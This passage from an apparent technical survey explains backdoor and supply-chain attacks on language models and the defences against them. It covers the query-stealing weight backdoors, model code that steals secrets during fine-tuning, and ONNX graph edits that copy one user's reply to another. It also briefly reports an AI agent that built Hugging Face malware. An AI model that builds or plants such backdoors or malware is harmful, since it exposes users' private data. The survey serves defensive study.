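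Before releasing the model, the publisher trains it to respond to a secret instruction that names a word. The model learns to repeat a user query from its training data that begins with that word, and to decline if it has seen no such query. The publisher has only its own queries to use at this stage, but after a company fine-tunes the model on different queries, the same instruction makes it repeat the company's queries instead.

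The attack targets the queries because they are often more valuable than the answers. A customer's letter to the insurer contains private facts, while the reply may be routine. A competitor who steals a set of well-chosen questions can also have another model write the answers.

Fine-tuning software often trains a model to predict the whole conversation, including the user's messages, so the model memorises some of the queries. Normally this affects only how the model would continue a user's message, which a chat service doesn't let visitors request. The attack uses a backdoor that lets the model draw on the memorised queries in its replies.

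Zhang and colleagues checked this connection with queries that start with "Please". When the fine-tuned model continued a user's message after that word, the next word was "give" 30% of the time, "provide" 16% and "summarize" 14%. In the backdoored model's replies to the secret instruction, the figures were 32%, 17% and 9%. For a model without the backdoor, the next word was "give" 42% of the time, and "tell" was second at 12%.

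### How much the publisher can recover

The researchers tested four open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, either general instructions or a set that included questions about finance. Fewer than 0.3% of the queries in these examples also appeared in the data used to plant the backdoor. The backdoor did not make the models noticeably worse. For example, the 7-billion-weight Qwen scored 71.3% on a standard test of general knowledge with or without it.

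In a realistic attack, the publisher doesn't know how the company's queries begin. Zhang and colleagues therefore took common opening words from public datasets and collected 2,000 replies for each word that seemed to work. The 50 most common words covered 88.5% of the general queries and 96.4% of the finance set. In the best of these tests, the attack recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word.

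An attacker who knew every opening word and how many queries began with it recovered 94.9% of the fine-tuning queries from the largest model, using about a million replies. Only 15,000 replies from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen contained about 40% of the queries, compared with less than 10% for a model without the backdoor.

Larger models leaked more. The table shows how closely replies matched real queries in the general-instruction data when the attacker used correct opening words. The score measures how far a reply matches a real query, starting from the first word, and 100 is a perfect copy.

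| Model | Average without backdoor | Average with backdoor | Best of ten replies with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 11.6 | 25.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 14.4 | 43.3 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 13.4 | 29.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 18.7 | 49.2 | 81.3 |

The averages also show that many replies start like a real query but continue with made-up text. This weakens the attack, because the attacker has no sure way to tell which replies are genuine. A query that appears several times is more likely to be memorised, but this gives the attacker less certainty than Luzon's Memory Backdoor did.

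The method also struggles with rare, random-looking strings. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* tests it on secrets such as API keys (the passwords that programs use) and recovers none of them.

A publisher may not know which online services use its model, because companies don't always name the model they started from. To identify these services, Zhang and colleagues added a second, harmless backdoor that makes the model give a fixed reply to a fixed input. After fine-tuning, a Qwen model gave the expected reply 99% of the time and a Llama model 81% of the time. Models without this second backdoor never gave it.

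### Defences against the query-stealing backdoor

A company could look for the backdoor by asking the model, in various wordings, to reveal its training data. This worked when the secret instruction was a plain request for that data. A differently worded request recovered 26.7% of the queries from the backdoored model and only 4.6% from a clean one. Zhang and colleagues then planted a backdoor whose instruction did not resemble a request for data. The same probe recovered 6.2%, close to the clean model's figure, while the real instruction still recovered 35.9%.

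Longer fine-tuning made the leak worse, because the model saw the private queries more often. LoRA gave no real protection, and the average match score for the 7-billion-weight Qwen was 30.6 with it and 29.8 without. Rounding the finished model's weights to eight bits did not help either. Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data made one Llama model refuse the secret instruction more often, but the attacker could ask for more replies and discard the refusals.

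Differential privacy stopped the leak but made the model much worse at its task. In a test with mathematics problems, the average match score fell from 50.9 to about 1, while the share of problems the model solved fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. Even a privacy budget of 100, far looser than any Feng and Tramèr studied, stopped this attack. This doesn't contradict their results, because Zhang's attack depends on ordinary memorisation, which a little noise disrupts, while their classifiers concentrate one record's influence where noise hides it least. A loose budget that defeats one backdoor may therefore fail against another.

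The most practical defence was to leave the queries out of the training objective, so that the model learns to predict only the answers. In the researchers' test, this cut the average match score from 29.8 to 5.2, below the score of a clean model trained in the usual way. They used TRL, a popular training library from Hugging Face, which at the time trained on the queries by default. According to the *TRL documentation*, the library now leaves prompts out of the objective by default for data with separate prompts and completions. For data stored as conversations, users still have to switch on a setting that limits training to the assistant's replies.

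This setting protects only the queries. The model still learns the answers, which may repeat a customer's name or policy number, and a company that trains on plain documents has no queries to leave out. The setting would probably not stop data traps either, because a trap stores the text that enters the model, whatever the model is learning to predict. Feng and Tramèr recovered whole questions from a BERT model that they had trained to predict only a topic label.

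## Model code that collects secrets during offline training

The query-stealing backdoor can recover ordinary sentences but failed on API keys and other random-looking strings. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can steal those too, by tampering with the model code instead of the pretrained weights.

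The attack targets a company that writes its own training scripts, prepares its own data, and fine-tunes an open model on a machine with no outbound network connection. The company then deploys the model through a service that returns only text. These precautions don't stop the attack because the company still has to run the architecture files that came with the model. During training, those files pick secrets out of the data and make the model memorise them. After deployment, an outside attacker recovers the secrets by sending queries to the model. In the main tests, the attack recovered more than 98% of the secrets exactly.

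### Why loading a model can run its publisher's code

Many companies load open models with Transformers, a free software library from Hugging Face, which also runs a large public repository of models. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that each model needs a configuration file, which lists facts such as the number of layers, and a modelling file, which defines the layers and their mathematics. Transformers includes modelling files for established designs, so users of those designs don't need code from the model's publisher.

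A model with a new design needs new code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of researchers who invent a new way for a model to track word order. A configuration file can't describe an operation that the library lacks, so the researchers publish Python files alongside the weights. Otherwise, everyone who wanted to use the model would have to write that code themselves.

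Transformers runs these files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. The files then have the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online discussions of this setting and its equivalent in another library, and found that many developers misunderstood it. Some thought it only let the library read a model's descriptive data, and others confused it with choosing a version of the model.

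Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in more than 45,000 repositories on five model-sharing platforms. Hugging Face had 36,697 of them, only 1.74% of its 2.1 million models. But Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models there required users to run the publisher's code. The share is probably much higher among popular models because they often introduce new designs, while most of the 2.1 million are variants of established ones. Anyone who wants to use a model soon after its release may have little choice but to run its publisher's code.

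Someone other than the model's original developer can add the malicious code. An attacker can copy a popular model, alter its code and publish the result as an improved version, or hijack a trusted developer's account and change the original.

Platforms do little to contain such code. When Siddiq and colleagues reviewed the five platforms in October 2025, only Hugging Face scanned every upload automatically, and one small platform relied on human reviewers. None ran custom code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The researchers also scanned the code and found a lot of careless programming but no clear evidence of widespread malware.

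### Why random strings escape attacks on the weights

A language model can memorise a sentence fairly easily because the earlier words make the later ones likely. In a letter to an insurer, "claim" or "policy" will often follow "I am writing about my", so the model has little left to learn. A random key has no such pattern. One type of key in Li and colleagues' tests has 48 random characters after a short fixed opening. If each random character is a letter or a digit, it has 62 possible values, and the characters before it don't help predict it.

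The attacker also needs every character. Suppose a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it reproduces the whole key is

0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 0.006

or about one in 160. Even at 99% per character, the chance is only 62%. A customer's letter with a few wrong words still reveals what the customer wrote, whereas a key with one wrong character is useless.

Secrets are also rare. They made up about 0.37% of the tokens in the business emails that Li and colleagues studied, so nearly all of the training went into learning other text. A key may appear only once in the whole dataset.

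The attack by Zhang and colleagues has trouble with all of this. Its replies often start correctly but then drift into invented text, so a secret in the middle of a message is easily lost. Li and colleagues recovered no secrets with it, but they used a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the size that had leaked least in Zhang's tests. A larger model might have leaked somewhat more.

Model code runs every time the model processes a training example, so it can search thousands of documents for the few that contain a key. The data traps of Feng and Tramèr could in principle capture a key, but they can't search for one. Li and colleagues did not test these traps.

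### How the code finds and stores a secret

The attack has three stages, all of which happen while the company fine-tunes the model.

First, the code recognises likely secrets. By the time a document reaches the model, the company's software has turned it into tokens, and a phone number or key may be split across several of them. The attacker therefore writes rules that work on tokens, similar to the pattern rules in data-loss prevention software. For example, an "@" sign followed by a domain name suggests an email address, and a word such as "password" near an equals sign suggests a login. The code misses any kind of secret that the attacker didn't write a rule for in advance.

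Li and colleagues tested these rules on real emails from Enron, the American energy company whose internal messages became public after it collapsed. In 18,302 emails that they had not used to develop the rules, the code found 98.9% of the sensitive strings. About 12% of the passages it picked out contained nothing sensitive. For postal addresses, only about a fifth of the passages it picked out contained a real one.

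Second, the code gives each secret an identifier and creates a new training example that pairs a query containing that identifier with the secret as the answer. The attacker wrote the procedure that generates the identifiers, so they can produce the same list later without knowing anything about the company's data. In Song's capacity abuse attack, the attacker regenerates the meaningless images in the same way.

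Each answer also includes a short check value calculated from the secret, like the last digit of a card number. If the model makes up a secret, the check value almost certainly won't match it. In the tests, the check never accepted a made-up secret. It rejected genuine ones at most 2.7% of the time, because the model had reproduced the secret correctly but not its check value.

Third, the code trains the model on these extra examples alongside the company's own data. It repeats each example several times because later training easily overwrites a string that the model sees only once. When Li and colleagues turned off the repetition in one test, the recovery rate fell from 99.75% to zero. The code also limits the extra training to the model's later layers, which reduces the damage to its performance on the company's task. Using more layers made the recovery more reliable but lowered the quality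 of the model's normal answers.

Once the company deploys the model, the attacker works through the list of identifiers and stops after four failures in a row, because by then there are almost certainly no secrets left. Li and colleagues calculated that recovering about 850 secrets would take fewer than 900 queries, even if the company had trained on eight processors that each kept a separate list. At one query every ten seconds, the recovery would take about two and a half hours.

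### How many secrets the attack recovered

The main experiments used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA to write email subject lines, answer patients' medical questions, or write Python code. Public datasets contain few real secrets because their publishers usually remove them, so the researchers inserted fake ones, such as phone numbers in the medical questions and API keys in the code. They matched the 0.37% density they had measured in the emails.

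| Task | Training examples | Fake secrets | Recovered exactly | Task score without attack | Task score with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email subject lines | 14,436 | about 850 | 99.08% | 0.241 | 0.234 |
| Medical answers | 12,000 | about 400 | 100% | 0.166 | 0.162 |
| Python code | about 6,500 | about 170 | 98.38% | 0.622 | 0.616 |

The code score is the share of test problems the model solved on its first attempt. The other two scores measure how closely the model's text matches a reference answer. All three fell by less than 3% relative to a model fine-tuned without the attack.

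The attack also worked on three larger models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, recovering at least 98.8% of the secrets in every combination of model and task. The effect on task performance ranged from a 1.8% improvement to a 6% loss.

The fine-tuning method had little effect on recovery. Recovery was 100% when the company trained all the weights, and 90.4% with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the main model in compressed form to save memory. When the company froze the model's last eight blocks of layers, so that training couldn't change them, recovery was still 99.8% because the code used earlier layers instead.

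The number of secrets mattered much more. On the medical data, the attacker recovered only 67% of the secrets from the 3-billion-weight model when secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, and only 17% when they made up 0.82%. At the higher density, the data held more than twice as much secret text as in the main experiment, but the attacker recovered less than half as much in total. With an 8-billion-weight model, the attacker recovered 85% and 47% at the same densities. A dataset can therefore contain more secrets than a small model can store, but larger models can store more.

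False alarms in the first stage would use up some of the same capacity. This could matter in a real attack, because the recovery rates above measure only how well the model memorised and returned secrets the code had already found. Li and colleagues measured recognition on real emails and recovery on planted secrets, but did not report testing the whole attack on naturally occurring secrets.

### Defences that Li and colleagues tested

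Differential privacy with a privacy budget of 4 kept the attacker from recovering anything, but the company also lost more than half of the improvement that fine-tuning would otherwise have brought. When the attack comes through code, the privacy protection runs in the same program as the attacker's files, and Li and colleagues point out that those files could switch it off.

Filtering the model's replies with Llama Guard, a separate language model that blocks unsafe ones, was less effective. It blocked 77% of the replies when the secrets appeared as plain text, but only 6% after the attacker disguised them. Llama Guard classifies text by its meaning, and a disguised secret looks like a meaningless reference number.

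Two defences aimed at the trigger also failed. One removes words that seem out of place from a user's message, but the attack still recovered 99.89% of the secrets. The other tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that makes the model produce the suspicious output. It found no working trigger, even though the researchers gave it part of the output's expected content.

Neither monitoring of the training run nor audits of the code, by four scanning tools and two AI models, exposed the attack.

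The attack still left traces that a defender could look for. Training took 13.8% longer, although a company training a new model for the first time might not know how long training should take. Li and colleagues suggest measuring how much each layer changes during training. They also think a specialist might find the malicious part by tracing the training data through the custom code by hand.

The tested defences did not include a sandbox, which would probably help little during training. A sandbox restricts a program's access to files and network connections, but this code needs only the training data that the company gives the model anyway.

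The company could remove secrets from the data before training, leaving the code nothing to collect. Li and colleagues recommend this for credentials, but their examples show that data is hard to clean thoroughly. In 2026 Canadian privacy regulators reported that sensitive information remained in conversations that OpenAI had used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review. A South Korean inspection in 2024 found national identity numbers and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

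### Malware that runs when someone loads a model

The malicious models that security companies have found on public repositories use more conventional methods. On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog found a Hugging Face account offering what looked like a small Llama model. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the files contained a program that ran if a user loaded the model with trust_remote_code on, before the library had read any weights. The program collected passwords and keys from the computer and uploaded them to the attacker's page on Hugging Face.

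An AI agent had built the malware and tested it on its own machine, so the malware stole the agent's secrets first. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims. But Hugging Face had given no warning about a second fake model from the same account, which contained no model weights.

Other attackers persuade people to run a program. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of an OpenAI release that appeared on Hugging Face's list of trending models. It included a script that downloaded data-stealing software onto Windows computers when users ran it. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads, though HiddenLayer initially said this number was probably inflated.

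These programs take whatever credentials they find on the computer and send them out over the network. On the isolated training machine in Li's scenario, the malware JFrog described could still have read passwords but not sent them. Li and colleagues' code steals from the training data instead, and the company carries the stolen secrets off the machine when it deploys the model.

Load-time malware can finish within seconds, and it has to do things an ordinary model doesn't, such as reading password files or opening a connection. Malicious logic inside the architecture works throughout training and uses the same kinds of calculation as the rest of the model.

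### What safetensors fixes and what it leaves open

Until recently, even opening a file of model weights could run a program. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, traditionally saved weights with pickle, a general-purpose Python format that can include instructions that run when the file is opened. In early 2025, heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* described two malicious models of this type that Hugging Face's scanners had failed to flag. One scanner apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle.

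Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file contains a header that describes each array of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, loading such a file cannot run code, because the format has no place for any. Hugging Face reported in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) that the format is now the default on its repository. Transformers loads safetensors files instead of pickle files when both are available. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's default settings have blocked the kind of malicious pickle file that JFrog found.

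Safetensors protects only the step of opening the weights. It doesn't cover the publisher's Python files, so a repository can contain both safe weight files and malicious code. Li and colleagues used safetensors in the project they built for their attack. The format also stores whatever numbers the publisher puts in it, so the backdoored weights of Feng and Tramèr or Zhang and colleagues would load without any warning.

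Attackers have also abused GGUF, another format, used to run language models on personal computers. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned 3.27 million repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely at the end of the model file, after the weights. Loading the model did not start the program, but the attacker later altered the chat template, the text that formats each conversation before the model reads it, so that the model printed a command for unpacking the program. The download count overstates the number of victims because a user would still have had to run that command.

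Hugging Face advises users to load a specific version of any custom code, because the publisher can change the files after a user has reviewed them. Loading a specific version would also have protected someone who had downloaded a model before the attacker altered its chat template, but it doesn't help if the code was malicious from the start.

The simplest protection against malicious model code is to leave trust_remote_code off, which rules out any model that needs its publisher's code. But Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reported a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious model run its code with the setting off. In July 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* described three similar flaws in diffusers, another Hugging Face library, with about seven million downloads a month. Both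 reports concern particular versions, so companies that rely on the setting need to keep their libraries up to date.

Some developers ask the maintainers of Transformers to add a new model design to the library. Users can then run the maintainers' code instead of the publisher's and download only the weights. This removes the opening that Li and colleagues used, as long as the company loads the model through the library. Other model formats store the computation graph with the weights, and an attacker can tamper with that graph without adding any Python files.

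## A changed computation graph that hands one user's data to another

Companies often convert a finished model to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores the computation graph together with the weights, so the same file can run on different software and hardware. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who edits the graph in such a file can make the model send one user's reply to another.

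The attacks described so far steal training data. This one steals data from people who are using the model at the same time as the attacker, so the model doesn't have to memorise anything. Suppose the insurer trained its model safely but had a contractor convert it to ONNX. A customer asks the chat page about a claim for a hospital stay. At the same time, a stranger sends a message that starts with the trigger and receives the answer meant for the customer. The customer also receives the answer and notices nothing wrong.

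The attack needs no Python files, and the operations it adds to the graph are of the same standard types that honest models use.

### Why servers process requests together

A language model generates its reply one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory. With a single user, the fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore batch requests from several users and run them through the model together, so that fetching the weights once produces a token for every user in the batch.

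Inside the model, a batch is a table of numbers with one row per user. Most operations process each row separately. For example, when the model multiplies the table by its weights, it computes each row of the result from the same row of the input. At the end, the server splits the table and returns each row to its user.

Users assume that nobody else in the batch can affect their reply or see it. Küchler and colleagues state this as a formal property called non-interference: each user's output must depend only on that user's own input. Let fᵢ be the output for user i when the batch contains the inputs x₁ to xₙ. Isolation requires that

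fᵢ(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) = fᵢ(x₁′, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ′)

whatever the other users' inputs are on each side. Ordinary processors do nothing to enforce this. It holds only if the graph keeps the rows apart from start to finish, and one badly chosen operation can break it.

### How the backdoor copies a reply

One part of the backdoor checks whether the attacker's prompt begins with the trigger, and the other copies data from one row of the batch to another.

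At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary for each user, and the server uses those scores to pick that user's next token. If the trigger is present, the backdoor overwrites the attacker's scores with the victim's. Suppose the model is about to tell the victim that an insurer has "approved" a claim. That word has the highest of the victim's scores, so after the copying it also has the highest of the attacker's. The same thing happens at every later step, so the attacker's reply becomes a copy of the victim's. If the server picks tokens with some randomness, the two replies may differ in places, because the server draws separately for each user from the same scores.

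The stolen text reaches the attacker as a normal chat reply. The model was supposed to write it, but for somebody else.

Without the trigger, the added operations copy the attacker's row onto itself, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. Unlike with Song's and Luzon's attacks, there is no drop in accuracy for the owner to find.

The change is also very small. Küchler and colleagues inserted the backdoor into Google's open language model Gemma-2B, whose graph has more than 4,000 operations. Copying replies in both directions required 19 additional operations, which added 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. A person reading the graph would be unlikely to notice the additions.

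### What the get, set and steer attacks obtain

Küchler and colleagues built three versions of the attack. In the get attack, the one in the insurer example, the attacker and the victim both receive the victim's reply. It works every time it is triggered because it copies numbers directly and doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

The set attack copies in the opposite direction, so the victim receives the reply to the attacker's prompt. It steals no data, but a customer who asked the insurer where to send a payment might receive an account number the attacker chose.

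Neither attack gives the attacker the victim's question. By the time the backdoor detects the trigger, the model has converted the prompts into internal numbers, and the original text is no longer there to copy. A reply often reveals much of the question, but it may leave out the most important details, such as a policy number the customer typed.

The steer attack can recover the victim's question. It adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal numbers while the model processes the victim's request, pushing the model towards a behaviour the attacker has chosen. If that behaviour is repeating the user's message, the reply includes the question. The steer attack alone would show this reply only to the victim, so the attacker presumably also has to copy it, as in the get attack.

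To find the adjustment, Küchler and colleagues fine-tuned part of Gemma-2B to repeat its input and recorded how the weights changed. The backdoor applies that change only when the trigger is present. They tested the backdoor on 100 random text samples and counted how often the full prompt appeared in the model's output. They tried two target replies, one that restates the question and one that repeats it while asking for more context.

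| Layers changed (the first is 0) | Restates the question | Asks for context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| 0 | 51% | 59% |
| 1 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 88% | 92% |
| 0 and 1 | 65% | 73% |
| 1 and 2 | 78% | 92% |
| 2 and 3 | 85% | 86% |
| 6 and 7 | 7% | 93% |

The results depended heavily on which layers were changed. Changing layers 6 and 7 had no useful effect with one target reply but gave the best result with the other. This would do little to stop a real attacker, who can try every layer before releasing the file.

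Küchler and colleagues also steered the model towards other behaviour, which victims are more likely to notice than copying because it changes their own replies. In one example, the model told a user who mentioned a stomach ache that it had to report them to a security team. When the target was a refusal, steering at the best single layer they tried produced an apology 67% of the time, while the unmodified model never apologised.

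### Who ends up in the attacker's batch

The server groups requests into batches mostly by when they arrive, so the attacker gets the reply meant for someone whose request is in the same batch and can't easily target a particular person. On a quiet website, there may be no one else in the batch. An attacker who keeps sending the trigger to a busy website will collect pieces of many strangers' conversations.

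The published backdoor also assumes that the attacker is first in the batch and the victim is second. A real server might place them differently, and the attacker would then have to keep trying.

The backdoor also keeps no data between requests, so an attacker who arrives a minute after the customer has left gets nothing from that conversation. Of the three stages of an attack, collection and release happen almost together, and only the waiting stage can be long. A customer who is still chatting may expose more than the latest question, though, because the reply may draw on the earlier conversation in the model's context.

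This backdoor would have no other user's data to copy if the server processed each request separately. Few operators would want to run a server this way, since they would need far more hardware to serve the same number of people.

### Earlier architectural backdoors

Earlier backdoors hidden in a model's structure made the model give wrong or useless answers but did not steal data. The first, according to Küchler and colleagues, came from *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), which added a path from the input image to a late layer of an image classifier. When a small checkerboard appeared in the corner of the image, the path sent a large disturbance into that layer. On a task with ten classes, accuracy was 80.2% on normal images and 10.0% on images with the checkerboard, no better than guessing.

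Such a backdoor helps the attacker because it can remain after the model's weights are replaced. Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared theirs with two backdoors stored in the weights, including BadNets. When they fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones, the BadNets backdoor slowly faded and the other disappeared after one pass through the data, while the architectural backdoor remained. When they then discarded all the weights and retrained the models on photographs of faces, both weight backdoors disappeared, but the checkerboard trigger still reduced the architectural model's accuracy to chance.

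*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from checkerboards to triggers of any kind. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024) applied it to language models, where a trigger word made the model add random noise to its own calculations. A survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), concludes that cleaning the training data, resetting the weights or fine-tuning will not by itself remove this kind of backdoor.

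Fine-tuning may be more likely to disable the data-stealing version. Its detector looks for the trigger after the model's first layer has begun to process the prompt, so fine-tuning that layer could change the values it checks enough for it to miss the trigger. This probably offers little protection, because companies usually convert a model to ONNX after they finish training it.

### Proving isolation with two labels

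Langford and colleagues used language models to look for architectural backdoors, but such a search can miss one. Küchler and colleagues wanted a guarantee, so their tool, the Batch Isolation Checker, examines a model's computation graph before deployment and tries to prove that no user's data can reach another user's output.

The checker gives each user in the batch a number as a label. It then follows the graph from the inputs to the outputs and works out, for every value the model computes, which users could have influenced it. A complete list of users for every value would take up a lot of memory in a large batch, so the checker keeps only the lowest and the highest label. That is enough to tell the important cases apart:

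- If the two labels are equal, only one user influenced the value.
- If the lowest is smaller than the highest, at least two users did.
- If no user did, as with the model's weights, the lowest label is +∞ and the highest is −∞.

When an operation combines two values, the result takes the smaller of their lowest labels and the larger of their highest ones. Each value also carries a set of flags, the most important of which marks random numbers. The full rule for combining two values is

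(F, a, b) ⋆ (G, c, d) = (F ∪ G, min(a, c), max(b, d))

where F and G are the sets of flags, a and c the lowest labels, and b and d the highest. The infinities make the weights neutral, since the minimum of any label and +∞ is that label, and so is the maximum of the label and −∞.

The random flag matters for operations that look up a position in a table. The checker can determine whose data the operation will fetch when the position is a fixed number, but it must treat a lookup at a random position as one that could fetch any user's data.

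For example, a model might multiply each user's input by its single weight, 2. The stranger has label 1 and sends the number 3, and the customer has label 2 and sends 5.

| Value | Number | Lowest label | Highest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's input | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Customer's input | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight | 2 | +∞ | −∞ |
| Stranger's output | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Customer's output | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Stranger's output with the backdoor | 6, or 10 if triggered | 1 | 2 |

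For the stranger's normal output, the lowest label is min(1, +∞) = 1 and the highest is max(1, −∞) = 1. Both match the stranger's own label, and the customer's output passes in the same way, so the checker certifies the model as safe for batches.

The backdoor adds an operation that fills the stranger's output with either the 6 or the 10. The checker can detect this without being given the trigger. Because the operation could return either value, the checker combines their labels and gets 1 and 2 instead of the expected 1 and 1, so it flags the model. It would also flag a graph that always gave the stranger the customer's output, because both labels would be 2 instead of 1.

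Later operations in the graph can't hide the mixing, because combining values can only lower the lowest label or raise the highest. The same rule can cause false alarms. If a graph added the customer's number to the stranger's and then subtracted it again, the customer would have no effect on the result, but both labels would remain. A match proves that the graph keeps users apart, but someone needs to investigate a mismatch to find out whether it is a real leak.

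The checker needs a rule for each type of operation, and most of the rules are simpler than the operations. For example, the rule for an operation that only rearranges numbers is to rearrange their labels in the same way.

### The scan of 1,680 model files

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection of converted models on Hugging Face. They used all 519 repositories with permissive licences, which contained 1,680 files totalling about a terabyte. The checker proved that 361 of the files kept users' data separate and found that 269 leaked information between users.

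The remaining 1,050 files, more than 60% of the total, received neither verdict. To be analysed, a file had to pass a general validity test, and the researchers' software had to work out the size of every table of numbers in the graph. The researchers also had to establish whether the model handled batches and, if so, how it arranged the users' data. The checker then needed a rule for every operation in the file. A file could drop out at any of these steps, so the lack of a verdict doesn't mean that it leaks.

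A company should find it easier to check its own model, because its engineers know how the server arranges a batch. They still couldn't complete the check if the model used an operation the check has no rule for, or tables whose size depends on what the user writes. Speed is not much of an obstacle, because checking the largest models took less than 30 minutes on a server with 32 virtual processors, and a company has to check each version it deploys only once.

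### How dynamic quantization leaks by accident

Nobody seems to have planted the 269 leaks. Küchler and colleagues traced them to dynamic quantization, a common way to make models faster by rounding their internal numbers to 8 bits while they run. Eight bits allow 256 different values, so the model has to spread those values over the range of numbers it is rounding. The size of each step is

step = (largest number − smallest number) / 255

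The leaking models set the rounding step from the largest and smallest numbers in the whole batch. Suppose the stranger's numbers run from −1 to 1, and one of them is 0.35. If the stranger's data is processed alone, the step is 2/255, or about 0.0078, and the model rounds 0.35 to 0.353. If another user's data raises the largest number in the batch to 3, the step doubles to 4/255 and the model rounds the same 0.35 to 0.345, so the other user's data has changed the stranger's results.

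Küchler and colleagues thought this would be difficult to exploit. A year later, *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed how to use it to read another user's text. The attacker sees the probability that the model gave its top choice for the next token, which some services reveal. The attacker then runs the same model on their own text alongside different guesses for the victim's token, until one reproduces the observed probability almost exactly. With an open model, the attacker can do all the guessing on their own computer, where the service's operator can't see it.

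The attack recovered between 99.6% and 100% of tokens in passages of up to 20 tokens. Guessing at random would take about 25,000 attempts per token, but the attacker can try the most likely next tokens first. On SmolLM2, a model with 135 million weights, this reduced the average to 985 attempts. The recovery rates exclude runs that took longer than four hours, which included 12 of the 100 runs on SmolLM2.

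These conditions favoured the attacker because the models were tiny, each batch held only two users, and the probabilities contained almost no noise. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a commercial service 20 times with randomness turned off, the probabilities still varied. This variation could easily hide the signal, and the researchers did not demonstrate the attack on a live service.

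A simple fix is to compute a separate step size for each token, so that other users no longer affect the rounding. Many serving programs already do this because it is more accurate, and it can also be faster. But Foerster and colleagues found that one 8-bit mode of vLLM, a popular serving program, used a single step size for the whole batch by default. The dynamic quantization tools in PyTorch and ONNX Runtime did the same, and SGLang offered it as an option.

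Küchler and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 on another accidental route between users, besides rounding. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. In some of these models, tokens from different users compete for places in those parts, so one user's text can affect where another's goes. An attacker could use this to steal prompts, though only slowly.

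### Serving software and input sizes

A proof about the graph doesn't cover the software around it. Küchler and colleagues assume that the server assembles and splits batches correctly, and that the compiler doesn't alter the graph when turning it into instructions for the processor. Serving software can fail without any tampering. In 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a caching bug had let some users see the titles and histories of other people's chats.

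Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Here is a GIFT* how an attacker could cause a similar leak on purpose. They used a known flaw to take control of an old version of vLLM and made it use the first user's stored context for everyone in the batch. When two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, the model greeted both as Alice. The model's own operations were all legitimate, so checking its computation graph would not have helped.

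Their defence, GIFT, tracks which user owns each part of the graphics processor's memory while the model runs. A small trusted program decrypts each user's data just before processing and encrypts the results with the owner's key, so the main serving software never handles readable text. It also prevents one user's data from mixing with another's, which should stop Küchler's backdoor as well. GIFT and a stricter version, which also protects users from the company running the server, reduced the number of requests a server could handle by 4% to 10.7%.

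GIFT works on live requests, so it handles inputs of whatever size arrives. An ONNX file often leaves the number of users and the length of their text open, but the Batch Isolation Checker has to fix both in advance because it labels every value. Its proof holds only for those sizes.

An attacker could exploit this with a backdoor that copies replies only when the input has exactly 300 tokens. If the insurer checks its model with inputs of 128 tokens, the copying never happens, so the labels match and the model passes. Küchler and colleagues warn about backdoors of this kind and recommend checking every deployed version of the model. An operator could keep the number of checks manageable by padding all inputs to a few standard lengths. Without padding, a chat service would have many lengths to check, since each conversation gets longer with every message.

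## A backdoor that activates when the conversation grows long enough

An attacker can build a backdoor into a model's computation graph by adding operations that check for an input of exactly 300 tokens. A model can also learn to respond to length from ordinary poisoned training data, with no change to its code or graph. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo trained models to behave normally on short inputs and leak data on longer ones.

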